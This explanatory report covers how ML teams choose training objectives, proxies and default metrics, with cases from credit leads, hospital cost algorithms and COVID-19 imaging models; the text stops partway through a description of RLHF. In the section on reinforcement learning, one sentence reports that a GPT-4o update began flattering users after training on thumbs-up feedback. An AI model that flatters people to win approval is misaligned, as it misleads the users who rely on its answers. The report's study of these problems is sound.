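# How convenience and deadline pressure shape which objectives ML engineers choose

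## What ML engineers choose when they choose an objective

In machine learning (ML), engineers fit a program, called the model, to data instead of writing its rules by hand. To do this, a computer can only raise or lower a quantity that somebody has defined. If a hospital wants to help patients who need care, or an employer wants to hire good sales staff, someone on the project has to choose which quantity will stand for "need" or "good".

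The word "objective" covers two quantities. The training objective is the quantity that training increases or reduces by adjusting the model. The evaluation target is the quantity people use to judge the finished model and decide whether to release it. Both are meant to reflect a construct, which is something people care about but cannot observe directly, such as healthcare need or helpfulness. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the construct, and its validity is how well it captures the construct.

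### From a goal to a number

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, followed one project along most of this path. One of them worked for six months as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company, and the project belonged to a subsidiary they call CarCorp. CarCorp sold car dealers the details of "leads", the trade's term for people who wanted a car loan but had poor credit or a short credit history.

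The broad goal was to keep dealers paying. CarCorp's project manager turned that into a construct, "lead quality". Colleagues disagreed about whether that meant, for example, the applicant's salary or the dealer having the right car in stock. They settled on whether a given dealer would finance the applicant. The natural proxy was the dealer's past decisions, which would have supplied the target variable, the data a predictive model learns to predict. But few dealers shared those decisions. The data scientists told the business side to invest in collecting them, and meanwhile both teams looked for a substitute in the data they already had.

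They found credit scores. CarCorp had these for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges, because US law kept it from getting exact scores from the credit bureaus without each person's consent. The business analysts said, from their knowledge of the market, that a score above 500 greatly improved the odds of a loan. The project therefore took as its target variable whether a score was above or below 500, which spared the data scientist much of the work of reconciling ranges that different suppliers had cut at different points. The usual training objective for a yes-or-no target like this penalizes wrong guesses. The data scientist judged the results by accuracy, which was at best slightly better than a coin flip, partly because many leads were in a range (476 to 525) that straddled the cut-off. Adding free tax statistics did not help. The team considered buying credit-bureau data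 but could not tell whether it would help without buying it first, so they dropped the idea. Two months later the company halted the project, before any decision about release.

The question changed from which dealer would lend to a person to whether that person scored above 500. Under the second version, applicants below the line might never have reached a dealer, even where dealers had lent to people like them before. Passi and Barocas decline to call the dealer-matching version the safer objective, meaning the one less likely to harm users or others, even if it is harder or more expensive to define or measure, because a model fitted to dealers' past decisions would also have repeated their past prejudices. The staff did not argue about any of this. Data availability, cost and the form of the prediction task shaped the project much more than anyone's view of what was fair.

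### Who decides

No single person at CarCorp chose the objective. The project manager set the goal, business analysts supplied the definition and the cut-off, a data scientist decided what the data could support, and the director of data science left data purchases to his staff. Dividing the work this way seems to be normal. For *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024), Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues surveyed 188 practitioners in 25 countries in early 2022 and asked who handles a project's requirements. About 56% named the project lead, 55% data scientists and 30% business analysts (respondents could name several). Around 17% said that nobody documents the requirements, which makes it hard to find out later why a team picked a given number.

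Roughly, executives and product managers set the goal, analysts and engineers turn it into a construct and a proxy, and engineers choose the training objective mostly on their own. The evaluation target is more often negotiated, and management usually decides on release. Even there, managers may take little ownership of the decision. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, a 2025 paper based on 25 interviews and a survey of over 300 people in product management, found that product managers see themselves as guardrails rather than the gatekeepers others take them to be, and that a diffuse sense of responsibility held them back from acting on ethical concerns.

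For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners who build products on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots. One of them worked on a team that scored "groundedness", the degree to which a chatbot's answers rest on the customer's own documents. She asked whether a bad score would lead the company to pull the product, and nobody answered. Her team recorded the score but had no launch-blocking check, one whose failure stops a release.

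### How training uses the number

In supervised learning, the team starts with a table of past cases, each with a recorded answer in the target column. The model uses the other columns to guess that answer. A formula called the loss converts the gap between the guess and the recorded answer into a penalty, and the training program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal settings to lower the average penalty. With the usual loss for yes-or-no targets, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded answer, which is about 0.11 for a probability of 90% and 2.30 for 10%. The loss measures only how well the model matches the recorded answers, not the construct they stand in for. If they are a bad stand-in, the model is fitted to them anyway, and a test on held-back rows of the same table will not expose the fault, because those rows carry the same error.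 For example, a model can predict patients' healthcare costs accurately and still misjudge who needs care.

Reinforcement learning does not use the column of answers. The model acts, for example by playing a move or writing a reply, a reward signal scores the behaviour, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The training objective is the average reward the model can expect. The score may come from people who compare replies, from a second model fitted to their judgements, from a program that checks whether code runs, or from users' clicks. OpenAI used thumbs-up data, for example, in a 2025 update of GPT-4o, which it withdrew because the model had begun to flatter people. Because the model generates its own behaviour, it can find high-scoring behaviour that nobody had in mind. The choice of reward matters more than it did a few years ago. The *International AI Safety Report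 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by over 100 experts, finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training (further adjustment of a model after its initial training on a very large body of data) and from extra computing at the time of use, and less from size alone.

After building a model, a team usually judges it on a benchmark or in an A/B test. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets the team compare models. In an A/B test, some users get the new version and others get the old one, and the team compares how the two groups behave. Every stage also has defaults, such as a loss, metric, threshold or recipe that applies unless someone changes it, so a team has an objective even if it never discusses one.

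### What convenience consists of

An objective is convenient when the alternative would take more of some resource, most obviously working time. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare, one of whom had led work on an essay-scoring tool for schools. His team considered a model with several targets, which would have matched the construct better, but dropped it because the code was fragile and a hassle to maintain. The decision about credit-bureau data at CarCorp came down to money, and van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees found experts expensive to recruit.

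Access to data is a separate constraint, since a bigger budget won't make a dealer share its lending decisions or a school district lift its restrictions on pupils' records. Collecting data can also burden people outside the team. A data scientist on a maths-tutoring platform told Guerdan and colleagues that he would not ask for more test scores even if he could get them, because testing takes time out of a crowded school calendar. Computing power can also rule out an option. One interviewee in the LLM study said that no municipality's current hardware could run such models. Developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is a strong reason not to train one twice just to compare two objectives.

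The effort of explaining a choice to colleagues also seems to matter a great deal. A data scientist working on content moderation told van der Maden and colleagues that her team reported the F1 score because it was "the easiest way to have one number". F1 combines precision (the share of flagged items that deserved a flag) with recall (the share of deserving items that got one), and she preferred it to showing the two separately even though her audience did not necessarily know what F1 was. The groundedness team chose its measure because product managers could understand it and colleagues objected to it least. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same from a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Participants distrusted elaborate predictors of long-run effects because colleagues want to know why a number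 changed and lose trust when nobody can tell them. Choosing a measure that colleagues understand is more than laziness, because it lets them argue with the measure.

Under these pressures, engineers tend to compromise on validity first. Guerdan and colleagues found that data scientists were flexible about how well a target matched the construct but rigid about predictive performance. One would proceed only if the model reached 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. It is much easier to set a firm minimum for predictive performance because, unlike validity, it is measured as a single figure.

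### A toy decision rule

The following rule is an illustration and not a finding, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a team has a proxy ready to hand and knows of a better objective that would take longer. It picks the better objective when

s × B > c × d

B is the harm that the better objective would avoid, s is the share of that harm that the team sees or is held responsible for, c is the cost of a day's delay, and d is the number of extra days. B and c are in the same unit, such as thousands of dollars.

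| Situation | s × B | c × d | The team picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: B = 40, s = 0.3, c = 1, d = 15 | 12 | 15 | the proxy |
| A tool cuts d to 5 | 12 | 5 | the better objective |
| A rule raises s to 0.5, with d still 15 | 20 | 15 | the better objective |
| The tool is in place (d = 5), but a deadline raises c to 3 | 12 | 15 | the proxy |

At the start, the better objective would avoid 40 units of harm for 15 units of delay, but the team, which answers for only 12 of those 40 units, turns it down. The team would choose it if the delay, d, fell below 12 days or the team's share of the harm, s, rose above 0.375. In the last row, a hard enough deadline cancels the saving from better tools, so better tools alone may not fix the problem. With both the tool and the rule, the team chooses the better objective even under that deadline, because it answers for 20 units of harm against 15 units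 of delay.

Real teams do not calculate like this. They rarely know B before release, and money, computing and explanation can only be awkwardly expressed as part of d. The rule also applies only if someone has already thought of the better objective.

### Rival explanations

Convenience is one possible reason teams end up with weak proxies. Others are commercial incentive, lack of knowledge and sound judgement, and they call for different remedies.

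A company may prefer a proxy because the proxy makes money. Making the better objective quicker to implement would not change that choice, because the obstacle is lost revenue, not delay. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. In more than 120 of them, researchers reported that firms give work in areas such as fairness and safety a lower priority than other development, and that staff who push for such work often meet resistance from leadership when it would cost money or delay a launch. Commercial pressure and deadline pressure are hard to tell apart here, since competition sets many of the deadlines. The difference should show over time, though, because a team that chose a proxy only to meet a deadline has a reason to replace it afterwards, while a company that profits from the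 proxy does not.

Lack of knowledge has just as much support in the same review. More than 120 of the 161 studies also report that practitioners lack the expertise the work requires. Some practitioners, for instance, ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant. Because each explanation appears in more than 120 studies, at least 81, about half the total, must report both, so counting studies cannot distinguish between them.

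Mussgnug's *AI Operationalism* gives a reason to doubt that ignorance is the full explanation. It examines models that predict poverty from phone records or satellite images. Many of them predict an index of household assets, which is openly available and correlates well with such data, but changes slowly and is therefore poorly suited to the frequent updates the models are meant to provide. Researchers still write that they predict "poverty", though they could just as easily name the index, which would take no expertise in development economics. Mussgnug argues that the looser word persists partly because it makes a convenient target look relevant to policy. His evidence is a pattern in published papers, not testimony about motives, but the wording is hard to explain by ignorance alone.

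Finally, the convenient proxy may be good enough, and the team may know it. The tutoring data scientist defended his workaround by saying that his application "isn't high stakes", and said he might be stricter in a setting such as university admissions. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined one such case at Netflix. Conclusions from 14 days of data agreed with conclusions from 63 days about 95% of the time. That figure overstates the proxy's accuracy a little, since about 79% of the 63-day results showed no significant effect, and always answering "no effect" would have matched those. The short test found 65% of the changes that would have been launched based on the long test. But it never favoured a change that the long test showed to be significantly harmful to the metric, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues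 reckon that running more short tests would more than make up for the beneficial changes missed.

The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' paper agreed that short-run and long-run effects rarely point in opposite directions, except in cases such as changes to content quality, pricing, and aggressive charging in games. But in both sources, the long-run outcome is one that matters to the platform, such as whether people keep using the service. A proxy can predict that outcome well enough and still be a poor guide to how the service affects its users.

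### What the evidence can show about causes

Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and only two ran controlled experiments. Researchers can learn from interviews which options a team considered and the reasons its members give, including drawbacks that no outsider would guess. They cannot learn what the same people would have done with another week, and it is more comfortable to tell a researcher "we had no time" than "it made money" or "we didn't know". Fieldwork like that at CarCorp lets researchers observe choices as people make them, but it covers very few projects.

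An experiment can change one factor, such as the time allowed, while holding the rest fixed, and so show that the factor makes a difference. But the tasks are usually small, and nobody's product depends on the result. Postmortems, which companies write after something has gone wrong, describe real systems with real stakes and can draw on internal records. However, the company chooses what to include, the writers already know the outcome, and the many occasions when the same shortcut did no harm don't get a postmortem.

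## Targets built from the data a team already has

According to Guerdan and colleagues, data scientists mostly start from records that an organization already keeps, often for an unrelated purpose, and look for a column that could stand in for what they want to measure. Social scientists, by contrast, normally define what they want to measure, design a test or questionnaire for it, and then collect the data.

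Targets built from existing data tend to go wrong in known ways. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) groups five sources of error under the name "target variable bias". The most familiar is measurement error. A court may want to know who will reoffend, but its records contain only new arrests. Another is that an organization sees only the outcomes of decisions it made. A court learns whether a defendant gets arrested while on bail only if it granted bail, so the target column has no value for anyone it kept in jail.

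At CarCorp, the car-loan business that Passi and Barocas studied, the eventual target variable started out as an input. Analysts had found that adding credit-score ranges to their other columns helped them predict who would get a loan. They asked the data scientists to predict the missing ranges, and this soon became the project's goal. A score above 500 stood for a dealer's decision, which stood for whether the applicant could get finance, which stood for lead quality. After the project failed, one analyst blamed the difficulty of telling bad credit histories apart rather than the difficulty of defining a good lead, since people have bad credit for thousands of reasons. Within a few months, he had come to see predicting credit scores as the problem the team was solving. Passi and Barocas report similar dynamics in several other projects.

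### What makes a target usable

To learn how the same kind of choice happens elsewhere, Guerdan and colleagues interviewed eight data scientists in education and seven in healthcare in late 2023. In the first part of each one-hour interview, participants described a model they had built and explained how they had picked its target.

In the second part, participants worked on an invented task. In the healthcare version, the goal was a model that would help an emergency department find patients with high "medical acuity". Participants could choose the model's target from five recorded outcomes, including hospital admission, death in hospital and a 12-hour stay. In the education version, the goal was to identify school pupils who were "academically at-risk", with outcomes such as dropping out or finishing with low grades. The researchers first told participants only how common each outcome was,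 then showed them how well a model could predict it. One participant objected to length of stay because a patient can spend 12 hours in a crowded or understaffed emergency department without being very ill.

Participants weighed a target's validity against four other criteria. Predictive performance is how well the model's predictions match the recorded outcomes. Simplicity is how easy the target is to explain and maintain, and resource requirements are what the organization needs to implement and maintain it. Portability is how easily the target's definition can be used elsewhere. For example, one participant settled for coarse veterinary records so that a model would work across different clinics.

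Participants tolerated flaws in validity if the stakes seemed low or if they could compensate elsewhere, for example by adjusting the user interface. Several had firm minimums for predictive performance, and one required an AU-ROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.7. If the target is whether a patient develops a disease, the AU-ROC is the probability that the model gives a random patient whose record shows the disease a higher score than a random patient whose record doesn't, with ties counting as half. At 0.7, the model ranks seven out of ten such pairs correctly. Like the loss, this measure depends only on what is in the record, so a model could reach 0.9 by predicting whom doctors diagnose, even if doctors missed half of the people who had the disease.

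A minimum for predictive performance is reasonable, because a target that nobody can predict is useless however valid it is. But it becomes a problem when performance has a firm cut-off and validity is left to judgement. Suppose a team has one target that fits the construct closely and scores 0.66, and another that fits it loosely and scores 0.78. If the cut-off lies between those scores, the team must drop the first target but can keep the second as long as its fit seems good enough. Over many projects, this would push teams towards whatever is easy to predict from the columns they have. Guerdan and colleagues call the gradual lowering of a standard over successive rounds "standard erosion", and in several projects they found that participants weakened validity to gain performance or simplicity.

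### Reworking a target until it fits

When a target fell short on some criterion, participants reworked it. Guerdan and colleagues group these changes into five strategies, with examples that range from careful to doubtful.

The quickest way to choose a target is piggybacking, or reusing one from an earlier project. A participant working on university admissions proposed predicting whether a student's college grade average would exceed 3.0, because other teams had used that figure. A reused target is easy to defend and allows comparison with earlier work, but it may not suit the new setting. One team discovered this after borrowing a standard metric for its essay-scoring tool.

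Composing means combining several outcomes. One participant wanted to predict the "academic work ethic" of first-year college students. He or she fitted a model that predicted grades from standardized test scores and used the difference:

work ethic = actual grades − grades predicted from test scores

A student whose grades fell below the level predicted from test scores was counted as having a work-ethic problem. Some evidence supported this. In an introductory class, students whose grades were low relative to the prediction were more willing than others to copy homework, and the gap between actual and predicted grades also tracked who stayed in college and graduated. But the gap also reflects anything else that lowers grades without lowering test scores, such as illness or a night job. These also lead people to drop out, so the gap could predict dropout without measuring effort.

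It can also be hard to persuade colleagues to accept combined measures. Another participant built a model that inferred student "engagement" from several outcomes. When the results showed that a new feature had not improved engagement, the engineers and product managers questioned the model. The participant thought the combined measure was more valid, but went back to single outcomes that these colleagues regarded as "hard data".

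Swapping replaces the target altogether, as CarCorp did. A researcher modelling complications of diabetes began with a cardiovascular outcome, found it hard to predict, and switched to kidney function, which was closely related to the blood, urine or similar biomarkers already in the data. The new outcome was easier to predict partly because these inputs were close to its definition, so it was unclear whether the model had found anything new. The researcher accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more about it in a clinic. That distinction is fair, but a later team that reuses the published target may not know about the reservation.

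Bridging is more careful. A participant at an online learning platform wanted to know whether rewritten content helped weak readers, but had reading-test scores from only a small fraction of schools. A colleague's paper suggested that pupils' performance in one early lesson was a good indicator of reading ability. The team trained a model to predict test scores from that lesson, checked its predictions against the scores they had, and then used it for the remaining pupils. They concluded that the rewritten content had helped weak readers a lot. The check makes this evidence much stronger than an untested substitute would, but it only covers pupils similar to those in the schools that shared scores.

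Refining keeps the target but adjusts its definition. Animal medicine lacks a mature coding system for diseases, so one participant worked with a vet to define conditions such as diabetes in dogs. They read clinical notes to find animals the current definition misclassified, added a rule (based on white blood cell counts, for instance), and repeated this 20 to 30 times. They stopped when about 10% of cases were still wrong, which the participant considered acceptable as long as the definition covered the disease's main features.

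One participant abandoned a project, despite strong support from colleagues, because no strategy worked. The model was meant to flag patients in a general clinic who were at risk of coeliac disease, and the first version predicted test results accurately. But doctors had ordered the test only for people who already looked ill, whereas the clinic would run the model on everyone. The problem didn't appear in any performance figure, because the patients in the held-back data had all looked ill too. The participant noticed it by thinking about who gets tested, and later came across case-control methods, techniques from medical statistics that suited the data. Someone with different training might therefore have rescued the project.

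These interviews are good evidence that data scientists make such compromises and of how they justify them, but not of how common the compromises are. Guerdan and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional networks and required relevant graduate training or at least a year's work in the field. Many of the best examples come from very experienced people, and novices may do less checking. Social media or finance companies, which have more data and different incentives, may choose differently. The participants also described their own successes, and nobody interviewed the clinicians, teachers or managers who worked with them. The invented task was not an experiment, since the researchers changed its wording and charts as the interviews went on and did not compare people with more time or data to people with less.

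### Cost as a stand-in for healthcare need

Researchers need access to a working system to see how a convenient target affects people, and companies seldom give it. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) examines commercial software that American health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers had unusually good access because they could see the software's inputs and scores, and the patients' later health and costs, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of one large academic hospital.

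The programme was for patients with the greatest need, but the software predicted their medical costs. This was a reasonable choice. Insurance claims record costs accurately but have no column for need, and health has too many dimensions for any single agreed measure. Such programmes also aim partly to save money. The industry usually judged algorithms by how well they predicted cost, as the Society of Actuaries did when it compared the ten most widely used.

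A patient's cost depends both on how ill they are and on how much care they get. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research on possible reasons, including transport, work and childcare, discrimination by doctors, and distrust of the health system. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicts cost accurately must, on average, give Black patients lower scores than equally ill White patients. This happens even when race is left out of the model, as it was in this software.

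The researchers tested for bias by checking calibration. If R is the score and Y is an outcome, the score is calibrated across the two groups when

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

In words, Black and White patients with the same score should have the same outcome on average. This was roughly true when Y was cost, since at the median score Black patients had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But it was false for the number of active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 conditions and White patients 3.8. A developer who checked the model only against cost would have found almost nothing wrong.

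Obermeyer and colleagues estimated how much this mattered by simulating a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also used the hospital's data to train three new models that differed only in their target. The table describes the roughly 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

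| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Compared with the model trained on total costs, the one trained on chronic conditions selects a group that accounts for 4.4 percentage points less of the spending and 4.3 points more of the illness. The differences are modest, but the proportion of Black patients nearly doubles. The count of conditions is also a proxy. Because people have to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, it probably understates illness among those with poor access to care, and the real gap may be larger. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests, which measure illness more directly, also showed Black patients to be sicker at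 the same score.

Doctors decided whether to enrol many of the patients, so they could have corrected the scores, but they did so only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health in each band.

Obermeyer and colleagues then took their analysis to the manufacturer, which repeated it on its own data for nearly 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company kept the same inputs and training process but replaced cost as the prediction target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

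The company seems to have had the data to measure health need, which would have been a better target, but no ready-made column for it. The software's inputs already included diagnosis codes, and the company could evidently count chronic conditions for millions of people. Cost was ready to use, whereas a health index required someone to decide which conditions to count and how to weigh them. Cost was the convenient choice in that sense, but industry habit and customers' interest in saving money also favored it, and the study cannot separate the three influences. The company's readiness to work on a fix suggests that profit was not the main obstacle, although the upcoming publication in *Science* gave it other reasons to cooperate.

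### What has changed in healthcare since

It is unclear whether hospitals now use a corrected version of this software. In 2019, the researchers hoped the improvements would go into a future round of development.

*Promoting Equity in Clinical Decision Making* (2023) describes how American medical societies have been removing race as an input to clinical formulas. In 2023, for example, a panel of the American Thoracic Society decided against considering race and ethnicity in work on diagnosing lung disease. Removing race may well be right for formulas that adjusted for it explicitly, but it would not have fixed the cost algorithm, which never used race.

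Research on targets has moved towards catching the problem earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) revisited the same choice between total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions, using a tool called AEquity that compares candidate targets separately for Black and White patients. AEquity needed only 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, to identify the least biased target. But the right answer was already known, and the better candidates were already in the table. A team that has only the cost column would still have to think of an alternative to compare it with.

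*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the cost model would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much healthcare people use. It proposes also asking whether a proxy is ethically adequate for groups with unequal access to care. The argument is persuasive for evaluations of how well a score measures use of care. If the score is meant to measure need, though, an ordinary check should be able to find the fault by comparing the score with direct measures of illness, separately for each group. Obermeyer and colleagues did essentially this. The harder problem is getting a team to make the comparison when its performance figures look fine.

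### Public datasets in a pandemic

In 2020, hundreds of research teams tried to build models that would detect COVID-19, or predict its course, from chest X-rays and CT scans. They needed images labelled with a diagnosis, which were easiest to find on the internet. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) reviewed these models in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Using Machine Learning to Detect and Prognosticate*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2021. They found 415 relevant papers from the first nine months of the pandemic and examined in detail the 61 that documented their methods well enough. They judged none of the models fit for potential clinical use.

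In most cases, the target was the label attached to an image. Anyone could upload images to many of the public collections, so nobody could be sure that a "COVID-19" image came from a patient with COVID-19. Some collections, which Roberts and colleagues call "Frankenstein datasets", combined others under a new name. As a result, researchers trained and tested models on overlapping images while believing that the sources were separate.

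The comparison group caused another problem. Sixteen of the 61 papers took their images of ordinary pneumonia from a well-known dataset of children aged one to five, usually without mentioning it. The COVID-19 patients were adults, so a model could get most answers right by telling adults from small children. Such results may have had little to do with lung disease. In an experiment cited by Roberts and colleagues, researchers removed the lungs from the images and could still "diagnose" COVID-19 with an AU-ROC of 0.68, just below the 0.7 that a data scientist in Guerdan and colleagues' study required before going ahead.

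DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, built models in the same way as the published ones and found that they owed most of their performance to shortcuts. This was partly because positive and negative images came from different datasets, so any difference between the datasets could help the model guess the label. The researchers also found that models may learn shortcuts even from more carefully collected data, and they warn that testing on images from elsewhere may not reveal the fault, because the same shortcut can work there too.

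Roberts and colleagues blame the urgency of the pandemic for many of these choices. They reviewed papers and did not interview the people who wrote them, so this is a plausible interpretation rather than a finding. Their figures allow a rough comparison. Of the 32 papers that used public data, 27 reused existing diagnoses whose reliability the reviewers could not judge. Of the 32 that used private data (three papers used both), 23 had diagnoses confirmed by a laboratory test. Both groups worked in the same emergency, so haste alone does not explain the difference, and the source of the images also mattered.

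The papers that used private data had better labels, but they also failed the review. Many of the 61 studies had too few COVID-19 patients, and only 13 reported testing the model on data from another source. One of those 13 had used images that were already in its training data.

### In defence of making do

Guerdan and colleagues call this way of working "bricolage", the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making things from whatever is at hand. Despite these cases, they conclude from their interviews that researchers should support it instead of replacing it with a plan drawn up in advance. Most teams cannot collect new data for every project, so a rule that assumes they can will be ignored or will stop useful work. They also argue that constraints lead people to good ideas. The participant at the learning platform said that with unlimited data the team would just have collected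 test scores for everyone and never looked for a substitute in an early lesson.

Guerdan and colleagues argue mainly against preregistration, in which researchers commit to an outcome before they analyse the data. Some have proposed the same for predictive models, with the target fixed before training starts. Guerdan and colleagues object that data scientists often discover what is wrong with a target only by working with it. The definition of diabetes in dogs supports their objection, since the vet arrived at the rules through 20 or 30 rounds of checking and could not have written them down in advance.

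But preregistration would also have stopped the switch from heart to kidney outcomes, which is the kind of change it is meant to prevent. The two cases differ in why the target changed. The vet and the data scientist changed their definition because it put particular animals in the wrong group, which is evidence about whether the definition was valid. The diabetes researcher changed the outcome because the first one was hard to predict, but that difficulty doesn't show whether the second was a better measure of complications. A team could remain free to revise its targets and still be more suspicious of the second kind of change.

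Guerdan and colleagues suggest that a team set a minimum standard for each criterion, including validity, before starting, and drop the project if the available data cannot meet them all. Validity would then be a requirement, like the AU-ROC cut-off. A validity standard is difficult to apply because it requires outside evidence, such as reading scores from a few schools or a vet's opinion of individual cases.

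The corrected hospital algorithm is perhaps the best argument for their position, even though it comes from a study of harm. Obermeyer and colleagues made a better target from existing records, without waiting for a perfect measure of need, and left the rest of the system unchanged. The COVID-19 researchers who relied on public images could not do the same, because no rearrangement of those images could establish which illness each patient had. For them, Roberts and colleagues recommend a shared database with systematic review of submissions, even if the review delays the data's release.

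## Default losses, metrics and thresholds

Once a team has a target column, it still needs a loss to train on, a metric to judge the result and a threshold for turning probabilities into decisions. Software libraries supply defaults for all three. In scikit-learn, a popular Python library, a data scientist can use three commands to build and test a logistic regression, one of the simplest models for yes-or-no predictions. By default, `fit` trains the model with logarithmic loss, `score` reports its accuracy and `predict` flags every case with a probability above 0.5. The data scientist can therefore get a loss, a metric and a threshold without specifying any of them or saying how harmful a missed case would be.

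Defaults can also determine things that the user never considered. *k*-means sorts data into groups, and the number of groups is a hyperparameter, a setting that the user fixes before training. *Hyperparameter not explicitly set*, an entry in an online catalogue of faults in ML code, points out that scikit-learn's version makes eight groups if the user doesn't specify a number. A company that runs it on customer records without setting the number will get eight groups, regardless of how its customers actually differ.

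### What the default loss aims at

Squared error is the usual default loss for numerical targets. Suppose five patients with similar records stayed in hospital for 1, 1, 1, 2 and 20 days. The single prediction that minimizes squared error is the mean, 5 days. With absolute error, another standard loss, the best prediction is the median, 1 day. A manager planning beds needs the mean, because means add up to the right total, but the median is more useful to a patient who asks how long people like them usually stay. An engineer can switch between the two losses by changing a few characters of code, but only after noticing that there is a choice.

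The logarithmic loss, the usual default for yes-or-no targets, is easier to defend because it favours calibrated probabilities, which match how often the outcome occurs. If 30% of similar cases are positive, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives them a probability of 30%. The team can decide later how much each kind of error matters. Flexible models can still be over-confident, so the team needs to check calibration before relying on it.

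### Accuracy when the outcome is rare

Accuracy is the share of cases a model gets right. Suppose 1% of 10,000 patients have a disease. A model that never flags anyone misses all 100 ill patients but is still 99% accurate, because it is right about the other 9,900. The table compares this model with an invented one that finds most of the ill patients.

| Model | Ill patients found | False alarms | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
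|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags anyone | 0 of 100 | 0 | 99.0% | 50.0% |
| Flags 380 patients | 80 of 100 | 300 | 96.8% | 88.5% |

A team that chooses between the two models by accuracy will pick the useless one. Balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on ill patients and its accuracy on healthy patients, ranks the other model higher.

This problem is well known, but accuracy remains popular. *Large Language Models in the Data Science Lifecycle* (2025), a survey of research on using LLMs for data science, counted 24 uses of accuracy, nine of recall and eight of precision. Many of those uses of accuracy may be sensible, since it works well enough when the classes are similar in size and all mistakes are about equally serious.

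### The 0.5 threshold

The best threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Let p be a calibrated probability that a patient is ill, C_FN the cost of missing an ill patient (a false negative) and C_FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive). Not flagging the patient has an expected cost of p × C_FN, and flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Flagging is cheaper when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

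If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the best threshold is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as harmful, the best threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. The default of 0.5 would leave a patient with a 20% chance of being ill unflagged. Counting a false alarm as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm for that patient is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 without a flag and 0.8 with one.

The scikit-learn user guide page *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* describes the 0.5 rule as "most certainly not ideal for most use cases". It gives the example of doctors looking for tumours, who would accept more false alarms to avoid missing a cancer. In another example, from insurance, the best threshold for the business is around 0.02. Under the formula above, that corresponds to a miss costing 49 times as much as a false alarm.

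Version 1.5 of scikit-learn, released in 2024, added *TunedThresholdClassifierCV*, a tool that tries out thresholds and keeps the one that scores best on a chosen metric. Its reference page lists balanced accuracy as the default metric, which implicitly sets how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. When 1% of patients are ill, balanced accuracy gives each ill patient 99 times the weight of each healthy one. With calibrated probabilities, the best threshold is then 0.01, the same as the share of patients who are ill. A clinic that considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm would want a threshold of 0.1, so the tuned model would flag far too many people. The user guide recommends choosing a metric that suits the purpose, and a second tool lets users enter a threshold directly.

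A team can easily overlook a bad threshold because AU-ROC is calculated from the model's predicted probabilities, which don't change when the threshold moves. With a bad threshold, a model could meet the AU-ROC cut-off of 0.7 used by one of Guerdan and colleagues' interviewees and still miss most of the people it was meant to find.

### The pairwise recipe for chat models

Developers of chat models commonly start from a standard recipe. They show people two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then assume that each reply has a hidden reward, r, and that the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

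P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to these choices and then train the chat model to maximize

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

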